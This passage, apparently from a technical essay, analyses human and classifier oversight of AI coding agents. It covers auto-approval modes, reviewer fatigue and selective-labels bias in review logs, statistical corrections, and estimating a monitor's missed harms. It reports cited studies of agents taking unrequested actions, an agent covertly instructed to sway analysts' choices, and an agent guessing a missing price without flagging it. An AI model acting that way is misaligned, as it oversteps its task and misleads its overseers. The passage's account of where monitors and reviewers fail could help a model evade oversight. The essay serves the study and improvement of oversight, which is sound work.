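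The pull-request comparison is weaker still. If future adopters of auto mode were already shipping 10 pull requests a week and everyone else 8, the 25% gap would have existed before anyone switched. Differences in skill could easily create such a gap if experts adopt auto mode sooner, because they would ship more with or without it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and rated each user's expertise at the task in hand. Each prompt from an expert led to about 12 agent actions, compared with about five for a novice. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. These success rates compare sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month, estimated value and broad type of user.

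Adjusting for that expertise rating would be complicated, however, because the model assigns it based partly on whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user. The study's measure of trouble also counts a user's pushback as evidence that something went wrong. An analyst who held either measure fixed while estimating the effect of corrections would be adjusting for the corrections themselves.

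Studies that follow adopters and non-adopters over time can remove some of these differences. The economist Suproteem Sarkar studied Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, before and after the agent became its default mode. According to Cursor, he compared an eligible group with other users. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter summary, lists 24 organisations with access and 8 without, and reports a 39% increase in weekly code merges. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the comparison group's change from that of the group with access. This cancels any constant gap between them, such as 10 pull requests against 8. The method still assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the agent, and eight organisations is a small sample for testing that.

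*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers and their use of AI tools. Its matched event study follows adopters and similar developers before and after adoption. It also examines how far gains on individual coding tasks carry through to the final output, which a count of pull requests can't show. Both studies estimate how AI coding tools affect output. Neither isolates the effect of replacing manual approval with a classifier, but Anthropic could have used either design to do so.

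### What independent logs leave out

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest independent source, a dataset of almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. Developers opt in by installing a tool from the company Entire that saves session transcripts alongside their code. About 69% of sessions used Claude Code, and about 16% came from Entire's own repository. The sample therefore favors early adopters who work on public code, and it contains no private company code.

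Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but according to a model's classification, they pushed back after 45.7% of turns with a correction, a rejection or a report that something didn't work. Counting only interruptions would miss most of this disagreement. The call that an agent makes when it has finished a plan accounted for 0.1% of all tool calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. This fits the high rejection rate for plans in Anthropic's figures.

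The two sources disagree about whether Claude Code or its users stop the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. In the independent data, Claude Code asked in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5–5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The sources cover different users and periods, so both results could be correct, but they don't describe coding agents in general.

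Some failures are missing from this dataset. If a developer abandons all of the agent's output, the tool never publishes the session. A model rated the success of the captured sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would fall to 65.9 if 10% of all sessions had been abandoned and rated zero, and to 51.2 if 30% had. If people often interrupt an agent several times before giving up on it, the dataset omits sessions where intervention failed, which makes intervention look more successful than it is.

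The sample also changed as it grew. Between April and September 2026, the number of repositories rose from 205 to 707 and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to about 69%. The share of agent-written code that survived into users' saved work rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. That increase could be due to better agents or to the new users.

When the agent wrote virtually all of the saved code, users kept 65.0% of what it produced, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate could reflect better output or less scrutiny. An automated security scan found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the first group and 0.15 in the second, so less scrutiny is a reasonable suspicion, although the tasks may have differed.

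*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) has nearly the opposite sample. It examined 290 reports about AI agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the action had been auto-approved, and in 31 the approval prompt gave the user too little information. People mostly write such reports when something has gone wrong, so the collection can show how failures happen, but not how often auto-approval leads to failure, because it lacks the sessions that went well.

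### When a classifier decides first

Human review data from Claude Code will look different from now on. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode is now the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. The software first applies the user's own rules for allowing, blocking or asking about actions. It then lets through most read-only actions and edits in the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to a classifier. Apart from a few special cases, a person sees a prompt only when a session reaches three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Approving that prompt turns auto mode back on, so the log may gain only one human decision. In some non-interactive runs there is nobody to ask, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues.

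According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex has an optional setting in which a second agent reviews its requests to leave the sandbox. If the second agent refuses a request, Codex must find a safer route or ask the user. OpenAI says sessions in this mode stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions under manual approval.

The effects on later human review data must be inferred, but some follow from the rules themselves. The prompts that people see after repeated blocks will come from very unusual runs. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If those errors occurred independently, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million sets of three (0.004³), so something about the run must make blocks recur. The agent may be persisting with a dangerous approach, or the classifier may lack context about the company's systems. According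 to Anthropic's documentation, the cause is usually missing context, so reviewers may be right to approve many of these actions.

If people review only the actions that the classifier blocks, their decisions would make it look worse than it is. Suppose the classifier checks 10,000 actions, 20 of which are dangerous. At the error rates in Anthropic's tests, it would block about 17 of the dangerous actions and about 40 harmless ones. A person who correctly reviewed all 57 would overrule the classifier 70% of the time, even though it was right about more than 99% of the 10,000 actions. That person would never see the three dangerous actions it let through, so a developer who retrained the classifier only on these human decisions would have many examples of its false alarms but none of its misses. This is the selective labels problem.

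The group that still approves every action by hand will change as well. When manual approval was the default, this group included everyone who had never touched the setting. It will now be mainly people who deliberately chose manual approval, along with users whose model doesn't support auto mode, whose administrators have turned it off, or whose organisation uses Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law. If this group rejects more actions than manual users did in early 2026, that won't necessarily mean that people have become more careful or agents more dangerous.

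## Experiments on how reviewers' decisions depend on what came before

If a reviewer's approval rate rises over a working day, she may have become less careful, or the later actions may have been safer. Logs rarely show which explanation is right. An experimenter can separate them by showing people the same proposed action after different histories and checking whether their decisions change.

### The same action after different histories

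Let a be the proposed action, h the run's history and r the reviewer's history. To isolate the reviewer's history, the experimenter fixes a and h, assigns r at random, and compares:

P(approve | a, h, r₁) − P(approve | a, h, r₂)

For example, 200 reviewers could see the same request to delete a folder, with the same account of what the agent has done so far. Half of them, chosen at random, would first review 5 harmless requests from other runs, and the other half would first review 60. If the second group approves the deletion more often, by more than chance would produce, the 55 extra reviews caused the difference. Random assignment is essential because people who get through 60 requests by choice may be hastier to begin with.

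When an experiment varies what happened earlier in a run, a good reviewer should often change her decision. For example, deleting a folder is less risky if the agent created it ten minutes ago than if it holds a user's only copy of her photographs. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, which can be a sensible use of context. Some also described paying less attention without noticing it at the time.

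A reviewer who has seen an agent make 60 sensible requests has reason to expect another one, but this should hardly matter when a request is plainly dangerous. Suppose she starts out believing that 1 request in 100 is dangerous, and experience lowers her estimate to 1 in 1,000. She then reads a command that is 10,000 times more likely to appear in a dangerous request than in a safe one. By Bayes' rule, she should now think the request is 91% likely to be dangerous, compared with 99% if she had read the same command at the start, so she should refuse it in either case.

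A reviewer who approves a request she should have refused may be tired, acting out of habit, or trusting the agent too much. Fatigue should lead to mistaken refusals as well as mistaken approvals, and a break should reduce both. Habit should only make the usual answer more likely, and a prompt that looks different might interrupt it. A reviewer with misplaced trust reads the request but gives the agent's record too much weight, so seeing the agent make an obvious mistake should make her more careful. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesises that people whose trust is high after one decision are more likely to accept wrong advice on the next, and that people whose trust is low are more likely to reject good advice.

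Varying only the number of earlier prompts can't separate these causes, because each additional prompt adds tiredness, practice at clicking "approve" and evidence about the agent. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time, so one person's approvals may have several causes.

### Seven actions that nobody asked for

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes close to the same-action design with human reviewers. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, each under one of three permission systems. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

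| Permission system | Prompts per person | Approvals of the seven actions, when shown |
|---|---|---|
| User decides on every action | 18 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) |
| Model allows some actions and sends the rest to the user | 10 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) |
| User sets "allow", "ask" or "never" rules in advance | 10.9 on average | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

Everyone in the first two groups saw prompts for all seven actions, with the same descriptions. If extra prompts had made people careless, the group with 18 prompts should have approved more of the seven than the group with 10, but it approved slightly fewer. This is only weak evidence against fatigue, because participants took about 11 minutes on average, and knowing that a model had sent them an action may have affected how they judged it.

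The 66.8% in the third group has a selection problem of its own, since people saw a prompt only if their own rule was "ask". Of this group's 245 chances to take one of the seven actions, 46 never reached a prompt because "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. If people had refused all 46, the approval rate would still have been 54% (133 / 245), well above the first group's 40.3%. The gap with the second group is smaller and could more easily be due to chance.

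So something other than this selection probably raised approval, but the experiment doesn't show what, because the systems differed in several ways at once and Yan later recruited extra people for the third group only. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that protection was already in place. Participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions they had previously said the agent should never take, so they were not simply applying their earlier preferences.

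### A dangerous command early or late in a session

The planted-command study that Anthropic published in August 2026 is also the best-known evidence on long sessions. The 1,053 testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, compared with 89% for the auto mode classifier. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat.

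In March, Anthropic had described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention after many prompts. The fall from 17% to 5% fits that description. But the August article did not report how Anthropic or its vendor chose the position of the planted prompt, and random placement would make the two groups comparable. It also did not report how many testers reached 50 prompts; if 100 did, the 5% would be five people.

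Without random placement, the drop could occur even if nobody's attention changed. Suppose careful testers always catch 20% of dangerous commands and hasty ones always catch 5%. If 80% of those who see the command early are careful, the early catch rate is 17% (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5%). If careful testers read so slowly that only hasty ones get through 50 prompts before the session ends, the late catch rate is 5%. Lasting differences between people are plausible, since in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, the autonomy developers said they gave their agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of work.

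A better test would give everyone the same number of prompts and randomly choose the position of the dangerous one before the session starts. The analyst would also have to account for anyone who quit early, since dropping them could bring back the same bias. Varying the breaks, the look of the prompt and the agent's visible mistakes would help separate the effects of fatigue, habit and trust. The classifier's flat rate suggests that the late commands were not much harder to recognise.

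Even if fatigue caused the entire decline, it would explain few of the misses. If testers had caught 17% throughout, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143, a difference of only 36 out of the 910 they approved. They were already missing most of the commands early in the session, so reducing the number of prompts would not necessarily fix the problem.

Adding these reviewers to the classifier would have helped very little. Of the 116 commands the classifier let through, testers refused 6, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%.

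The testers weren't working on their own projects, and they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Developers might also read less carefully after months with the same tool. It's unclear how much experience the testers had. They are "professional testers" in Anthropic's text but "paid developers" in the chart caption that Willison (2026) described. The decline may well occur in other settings, though the exact rates may differ.

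### When the agent's work looks reasonable

Reviewers can also misjudge an action because the steps leading up to it look sensible. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

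In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once. Among completed attempts, the person and agent together failed 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 searches for tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 price comparisons between aquarium passes and daily tickets. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price, so it estimated one. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer.

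The researchers then showed 12 people, eight of them from the first study, finished runs with different kinds of summary. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. Each kind of summary was shown with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the differences.

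The last study was better controlled. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with a version of the original interface and four with a new one, which linked a checklist to the full record of the run. The researchers balanced the order and the tasks across participants. Accuracy was 72.9% (35 of 48 judgments) with the original interface and 77.1% (37 of 48) with the new one.

The published averages imply that people missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new one's more convenient account of the run did not help them catch more errors. The two extra correct judgments came from people no longer rejecting correct answers. When people missed an error, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new interface, compared with 3.64 with the old one. With 11 misses on each side, the size of this increase is very uncertain (the standardised effect was 0.85, with a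 95% interval from 0.01 to 1.88).

A sensible process is evidence that an answer is right, but reviewers can't use it to detect a wrong price or an unread page. Reviewers can also trust an agent's plan too much before the agent starts. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. Reviewers who approve a plan on that basis may then read the individual actions less closely.

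Researching a model's answers online can make people more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found this in *Confirmation bias*, where participants had been told that the model was usually but not always right. In a separate experiment with 192 participants, reading the model's arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. These participants judged answers to questions, not agent actions.

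### When the agent has argued for an option

Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an experiment that Anthropic reported in October 2026. Fifty experienced analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. They had to make four choices of method, each with two reasonable options. Without telling the analysts, the researchers instructed the agent to favour one option, drawn at random, and to argue for it without distorting the data.

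Analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When they had stated a preference before hearing the agent's case, they switched in 60% of cases if the agent disagreed and in 6% if it agreed. A lottery decided which side the agent took, so this difference shows that its arguments changed people's decisions. It doesn't show that they decided badly, since both options were defensible.

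The influence on the final recommendation was weaker. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that 54% of analysts recommended expanding the programme when the agent favoured expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. In the main analysis, the effect on the overall recommendation did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance (one-sided p = 0.069).

Mediafax reports that 77% of the analysts reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, while only 15% explicitly credited the AI. A developer who trains on reviewers' written reasons as well as their approvals may therefore be training partly on the agent's own arguments.

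### How much reviewers disagree

Two reviewers can give different answers even when neither is tired. Researchers often measure agreement with *kappa*, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Two reviewers who each approve half of all actions would agree 50% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 76% of the time, kappa is 0.52 (0.26 / 0.50). When reviewers approve nearly everything, chance agreement is much higher. Two reviewers who each approve 97% of actions and agree on 97% of them have a kappa of only 0.48.

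In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 for agreement between three characters played by a language model on 125 coding-agent actions. Most of the actions were chosen to be hard to judge, and Turan labelled each as safe, needing approval or blocked. The "pragmatic" character called 87 actions safe, while the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Turan's instructions gave the characters these different attitudes, so the kappa can't show how much human reviewers disagree.

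In Yan's study, three annotators agreed closely (kappa 0.89) on whether a tool handles sensitive data and whether it affects other people. But people can agree on what a tool does and still disagree on whether to allow its use. The 34 participants who decided on every action split 12 to 22 on permanently deleting an old timesheet, for example. Their decisions on the seven unrequested actions give a kappa of about 0.14. Including the 11 required actions, which people nearly always approved, would raise it.

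When reviewers disagree this much, an apparent order effect in a log may just reflect a change of reviewer. If a more lenient reviewer takes over every afternoon, approvals will rise even though neither reviewer's standards have changed.

Turan also reports that sending more actions to a person can make an agent less safe, but this result comes from a model of fatigue, not from observing reviewers. Turan assumes that a reviewer catches every dangerous action in her first C reviews, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With C = 25, she has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous action at her fiftieth review. In the simulation, 57% of dangerous actions get through if she reviews everything, compared with 42% if she reviews only the riskiest 64% of actions.

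This result depends on the assumed curve, in which extra reviews of harmless actions use up attention that the reviewer needs for dangerous ones. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% early in a session, less than the model's minimum for an exhausted reviewer. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. Without a measured curve, a company can't use the simulation to decide how many actions to send for review.

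### What an approval label records

An approval label records a judgment that a particular person made after a particular series of earlier decisions. Averaged over reviewers, the chance that an action gets approved is:

P(approve | a, h) = Σᵣ P(approve | a, h, r) × P(r | h)

The last term is the share of reviewers with each history among those who see this action at this point in a run. If a company changes its shifts or the order of its review queue, that share changes, and the approval rate for the same action can change too.

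If two agents each proposed the same 100 dangerous commands, one early in a session and the other after 50 prompts, reviewers would reject 17 from the first agent and 5 from the second at the rates in Anthropic's study. The first agent would therefore appear more than three times as dangerous. A monitor trained on these labels would receive 178 dangerous commands marked as approved, 95 of them proposed after 50 prompts.

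Restoring a run to a saved state and comparing the outcomes of the reviewer's decision and the alternative doesn't remove the influence of earlier prompts. It resets the agent's files and messages, but not the reviewer's attention or her memory of earlier decisions. If she approved a harmful command at her sixtieth prompt, the comparison can show that refusing would have been better, but not whether she would have refused the same command at her fifth. If she rewrote the command, the comparison measures the effect of her correction at prompt 60, which may be worse than the one she would have written earlier.

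A reviewer's history also affects the outcome measure if she judges which result is better. Her second review of the same state would not be independent, because she may remember the state, so the experimenter needs to randomly assign different reviewers to different histories. To detect the problem in ordinary logs, an analyst needs at least an identifier for each reviewer, the position of each prompt in her session, and her recent decisions, including those from other runs.

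## Correcting existing records by statistical adjustment

An analyst who already has a review log can try to remove the bias by calculation. The database writes are a convenient test case because the true average effect of intervening on them is +4 points, while the raw comparison gives −29.

### Reweighting the database writes

The simplest correction is *stratification*, which compares clean writes with other clean writes and troubled writes with other troubled writes. Averaging the two differences, weighted by the number of writes in each group, gives the correct difference of +4 points.

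Real histories don't sort neatly into two groups. Describing each one by 20 yes-or-no features would give more than a million possible combinations, most of which would contain no writes. *Inverse propensity weighting* needs only one number per write, its propensity e(h), which is the probability that a write with history h receives an intervention. Each write is then weighted by the inverse of the probability of the decision it received. For example, reviewers intervened on 1 in 20 clean writes, so each clean write that received an intervention counts as 20.

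| History and decision | Writes | Successes | Weight | Weighted writes | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, intervention | 40 | 36 | 1 / 0.05 = 20 | 800 | 720 |
| Troubled, intervention | 160 | 80 | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 200 | 100 |
| Clean, no intervention | 760 | 684 | 1 / 0.95 ≈ 1.05 | 800 | 720 |
| Troubled, no intervention | 40 | 12 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 200 | 60 |

The weighted success rate is 82% with intervention (820 / 1,000) and 78% without (780 / 1,000), which recovers the +4 points. The method works because each weighted group contains 800 clean writes and 200 troubled ones, the same mix as the full set.

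Now suppose the log has no history field. The analyst knows only that reviewers intervened on 200 of the 1,000 writes, and so assigns every write a propensity of 20%. The estimates become 58% with intervention (116 × 5 / 1,000) and 87% without (696 × 1.25 / 1,000). The difference is back to −29 points, and the analyst cannot tell from the calculation that the adjustment has failed.

### What the weights assume

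Weighting gives the right answer only if the log records every confounder. Formally, among cases with the same recorded history, the decision must be independent of both potential outcomes:

(Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ I | h

An analyst can't verify this assumption from the log, because it concerns outcomes that nobody saw. It is hardest to believe when the decision-maker was judging the same thing the analyst wants to know. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical example. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient they don't expect to recover, and once the patient dies, nobody can tell whether the doctors were right. The doctors may also have relied on bedside signs that were never recorded. An analyst faces the same difficulty when a reviewer rejects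 a command because something about it looks wrong.

Weighting also requires overlap, meaning that each decision must have some chance of occurring after every kind of history (0 < e(h) < 1). If reviewers stopped every troubled write, the log would contain none that were left alone, and the weight for such a write would be 1/0. A company that sends every deletion to a person may have a sensible safety rule, but it can't use its log to estimate the rule's effect.

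Very small propensities also cause problems. If reviewers had intervened on only 4 of the 800 clean writes, each would count as 200, and a different result in one of them would move the estimated success rate by 20 points. Unlike a hidden confounder, this problem is visible in the log. Analysts usually leave out the histories where one decision almost never occurs, but the estimate then applies only to the histories that remain.

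### Doubly robust estimation

In practice, analysts have to estimate propensities, and their estimates may be wrong. *Doubly robust estimation* adds a second model, which predicts the outcome from the history. If m₁(h) is the predicted success rate with an intervention, then:

E[Y(1)] ≈ average over all cases of [ m₁(h) + (I / e(h)) × (Y − m₁(h)) ]

The first term predicts what would happen to every write if reviewers intervened on it. The second term corrects those predictions using the errors observed on writes where reviewers did intervene. A corresponding formula estimates E[Y(0)].

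Suppose the outcome model is crude and predicts 70% for every write, which is 20 points too low for clean writes and 20 points too high for troubled ones. With the correct propensities, the second term adds 16 points for the clean writes (0.8 × 20) and subtracts 4 for the troubled ones (0.2 × 20), so the estimate is 70 + 16 − 4 = 82%. If instead the outcome model is right and the propensities are wrong, the prediction errors average zero within each history and the estimate is still 82%, so only one of the two models has to be correct. If both are wrong, because the analyst uses the 70% prediction and the 20% propensity for every write, the estimate is 58%, the same as the raw success rate.

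Rambachan and colleagues show that when both models are slightly wrong, the resulting error depends on the product of their individual errors, so two small errors make a much smaller one. They also fit the models on one part of the data and apply them to another, which stops the models from fitting the noise in the cases they are correcting. In a simulation with 5,000 cases and 500 recorded features, the squared error of their estimator was 1.9% larger than that of an ideal version that used the true models, compared with 18.4% larger for a simpler method with neither precaution.

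Despite its reassuring name, this method offers no protection against a confounder that is missing from the log, because that confounder is also missing from both models.

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, applied these methods to a real agent's logs. Seven students talked to a health coach built on a language model and rated 280 of its 350 turns. Ozolcer and Bae wanted to know how ratings and task results would change if the coach always used a tool, such as a web search, or never did. They had to correct for two kinds of selection, because the coach used tools more in some situations than others and the students rated only some turns. Their doubly robust estimate divides by both the probability of the coach's choice and the probability that the turn was rated.

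Estimated propensities can be rough. In this study, the estimated probabilities for tool choice differed from the observed frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average. If the true propensity is 36% and the estimate is 20%, a case gets a weight of 5 instead of 2.8. Always using a tool had the highest estimated overall value, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 for never using one. It appeared to harm users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, though the study divided seven people into four groups, so at least one group contained a single person.

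### Why weights become unstable in long runs

Each database write involved a single decision. Evaluating a new review policy across a whole run is harder, because the analyst must reweight every decision in it. If π_old is the probability of a decision under the policy that produced the log, and π_new is its probability under the policy of interest, the weight of a run is:

W = ∏ₜ π_new(dₜ | hₜ) / π_old(dₜ | hₜ)

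Suppose reviewers intervened half the time at each of ten decision points, and a manager wants to know what would happen if they always intervened. Only about one run in 1,024 received all ten interventions, so a log of 1,000 runs contains about one such run, which the adjustment weights as 1,024 runs. With twenty decision points, the manager would need about a million runs to find one.

Smaller changes in policy are easier to evaluate. If the new policy raised the chance of intervention from 50% to 60% at each of the ten points, 1,000 logged runs would be as informative as roughly 676 runs collected under the new policy. If it raised the chance to 80%, they would be as informative as about 46. The log can therefore help a manager decide whether to review slightly more often, but it is of little use for planning a complete change.

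The problem is much worse when the policy under evaluation is the agent itself, since an agent chooses among countless possible texts instead of two or three review decisions. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used runs from one agent to predict how others would perform, with no human reviewers involved. The weights ranged over roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Over six comparisons, the correlation between the agents' predicted and true rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement, averaged −0.61 for plain weighting, −0.15 for doubly robust estimation, and 0.82 for the researchers' own method, which simulates the agent's environment. The researchers had an interest in that last result, and most comparisons involved just five versions of one agent, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The spread of the weights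 is a more reliable finding because it follows from multiplying so many ratios.

Analysts often cap large weights so that the estimate varies less, but the capped estimate is no longer correct on average. Ozolcer and Bae capped weights at 50, which would make the one useful run in the ten-decision example count as 50 runs instead of 1,024. They also treated each turn as a separate decision, and they don't claim an unbiased estimate of a policy's long-term value. Treating turns separately also suits anyone who only wants the effect of one intervention given its history. That estimate needs only one propensity, and it assumes that later review proceeds as usual.

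### Bounds when the log is missing something

An analyst who doubts that the log contains every confounder can still calculate the range of effects compatible with the data. Reviewers intervened on 200 of 1,000 database writes, and 116 of those succeeded. If they had intervened on the other 800 as well, the overall success rate would have been between 11.6% (all 800 fail) and 91.6% (all 800 succeed). Of those 800 writes, 696 succeeded without intervention, so the success rate with no interventions at all would have been between 69.6% and 89.6%, depending on how the 200 reviewed writes would have turned out. The average effect of intervention is therefore between −78 points (11.6 − 89.6) and +22 points (91.6 − 69.6).

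The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind from 1989 onwards. When the outcome is either success or failure, the bounds are always 100 percentage points wide and always include zero, so without further assumptions no one can tell from a log whether intervening helps or harms on average.

Rambachan and colleagues narrow the range by limiting how much the unseen outcomes can differ from the seen ones. In one version, the analyst assumes that, among cases with the same recorded features, the unseen rate is between Γ_low and Γ_high times the seen rate. Setting both to 1 amounts to assuming no hidden confounding. Other methods limit how strongly hidden factors influenced the decisions, but Rambachan and colleagues argue that this influence is hard to judge when people made the decisions.

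The framework of Rambachan and colleagues concerns outcomes that are missing after one decision, but the same limit can apply to both potential outcomes here. Suppose unseen success rates are within 10% of the seen ones, so that a seen rate of 90% implies an unseen rate between 81% and 99%. The average effect then lies between about −4 and +12 percentage points. The range excludes zero only if the limit is about 5% or less. Rambachan and colleagues call the point at which a conclusion fails its "breakdown" level. Readers can decide whether hidden differences that large are plausible.

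Most of this uncertainty comes from the 760 clean writes that reviewers left alone. For troubled writes alone, the estimated effect of +20 points stays above zero until unseen rates differ from seen ones by about 59%. The log is therefore much better evidence for intervening on troubled writes than on all writes.

Bounds are only as trustworthy as the limits they assume. The supervisor who read customers' emails stopped troubled writes that, if allowed, would have succeeded only half as often as the ones she let through. Assuming that unseen rates were within 10% of the seen ones would have excluded the true effect of +20 points. Allowing unseen rates between 0.5 and 1.6 times the seen ones includes it, but widens the range to between about −34 and +20 points.

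Other information can help set the limits. Rambachan and colleagues suggest using a related outcome that is always visible, such as whether someone refused a mortgage later defaulted on a credit card. Experts can also estimate the hidden outcomes. Shen and colleagues had data on 2,497 cardiac arrest patients, 1,429 of whom had outcomes hidden by treatment decisions or by another fatal condition. For each of these patients, three to five experts estimated the chance of recovery under continued treatment. Prediction models that ranked the other patients about equally well gave noticeably different estimates for these patients, which ordinary testing would have missed. A company could likewise ask several engineers what a rejected command would have done, although Shen and colleagues stress that such estimates are opinions, not observed outcomes.

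A range can also be enough for a decision. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (preliminary draft), Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study algorithms whose accuracy and fairness depend on partly unseen outcomes. If the decisions that determined which outcomes were seen depended only on recorded features, and overlap holds, they can calculate the best available trade-offs exactly. Otherwise, they get a range. Even with a range, for some measures of accuracy and fairness, they can sometimes construct an algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the unseen outcomes are.

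### Learning from strict and lenient reviewers

Differences in how often reviewers approve actions can tighten the bounds if the actions are assigned to reviewers at random. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 proposed writes at random. The strict one approves 600, of which 12 cause harm, and the lenient one approves 950, of which 57 cause harm. Based on the strict reviewer's records alone, the share of proposed writes that would cause harm if executed could be anywhere from 1.2% (if none of the rejected writes were harmful) to 41.2% (if all 400 were). Based on the lenient reviewer's records, it is between 5.7% and 10.7%. Since both reviewers received the same mix of writes, apart from chance variation, the narrower range applies to all the writes.

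Analysts often want a single figure for the effect of intervening. Suppose the strict reviewer intervenes on 40% of writes and the lenient one on 20%, and their runs succeed 80% and 76% of the time. Dividing the 4-point difference in success by the 20-point difference in interventions gives an estimate that each extra intervention raises the chance of success by 20 points. This is the average effect on the writes that only the strict reviewer would stop, as long as she also stops everything the lenient one would. Statisticians call this condition *monotonicity*, and Rambachan and colleagues consider it particularly unlikely to hold when the comparison relies on randomly assigned decision-makers.

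Without monotonicity, the figure can be badly wrong. Suppose both reviewers would stop the same 10% of writes. The strict one would also stop another 30%, raising the chance of success by 10 percentage points on each, while the lenient one would stop a different 10%, raising it by 30 points on each. These additional interventions raise each reviewer's overall success rate by 3 points, so the two rates are equal. Dividing the difference in success rates, which is zero, by the difference in intervention rates gives an estimated effect of zero, even though every one of the additional interventions raises the chance of success. This could easily happen when reviewers have different expertise, for instance if one knows databases and the other knows the company's customers. The bounds on harm would still hold because they don't depend on monotonicity.

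Both methods fail if the lenient reviewer works nights and gets different tasks. They also assume that the reviewer's identity affects the outcome only through the recorded decision. This assumption is doubtful for agents, because they read the reason for a rejection and act on it. If the strict reviewer also writes clearer explanations, the estimated effect of her extra interventions will include the benefit of her explanations.

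### Checking what a monitor misses

The same weighting can correct a monitor's apparent catch rate. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 10,000 actions, and reviewers find that 60 are harmful. Reviewers also check a random 99 of the 9,900 unflagged actions and find 1 harmful one. Among the actions they checked, the monitor caught 60 of 61 harmful ones, or 98%. But each unflagged action in the sample represents 100 unflagged actions, so the monitor missed an estimated 100 harmful actions. Its corrected catch rate is 60 / (60 + 100) = 37.5%.

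Colin Begg and Robert Greenes described this correction in 1983 for medical tests, where doctors are more likely to order a definitive examination after a positive result. The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result and other recorded features, the choice of whom to examine doesn't depend on who is ill.

The 37.5% catch rate is an estimate based on one harmful action found in a sample of 99 unflagged actions. The 95% interval for the number of missed harmful actions runs from about 3 to 545, so the catch rate could be between 10% and 96%. If reviewers had checked 990 unflagged actions and found 10 harmful ones, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would shrink to roughly 25–56%. A company can get a more precise estimate from the same effort by sampling more heavily among actions that the monitor nearly flagged, as long as it records the sampling rates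 and uses them to weight the results.

Random selection matters as much as sample size. If the 99 unflagged actions had been chosen because users complained about them, 20 might be harmful. Multiplying by 100 would then suggest 2,000 missed harmful actions and a catch rate of 3%, far below the monitor's true rate. The correction also relies on reviewers recognising harm, which the testers in Anthropic's planted-command study usually failed to do. If reviewers overlook harmful actions in the unflagged sample, the corrected catch rate will still be too high.

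### Combining a log, an experiment and replayed outputs

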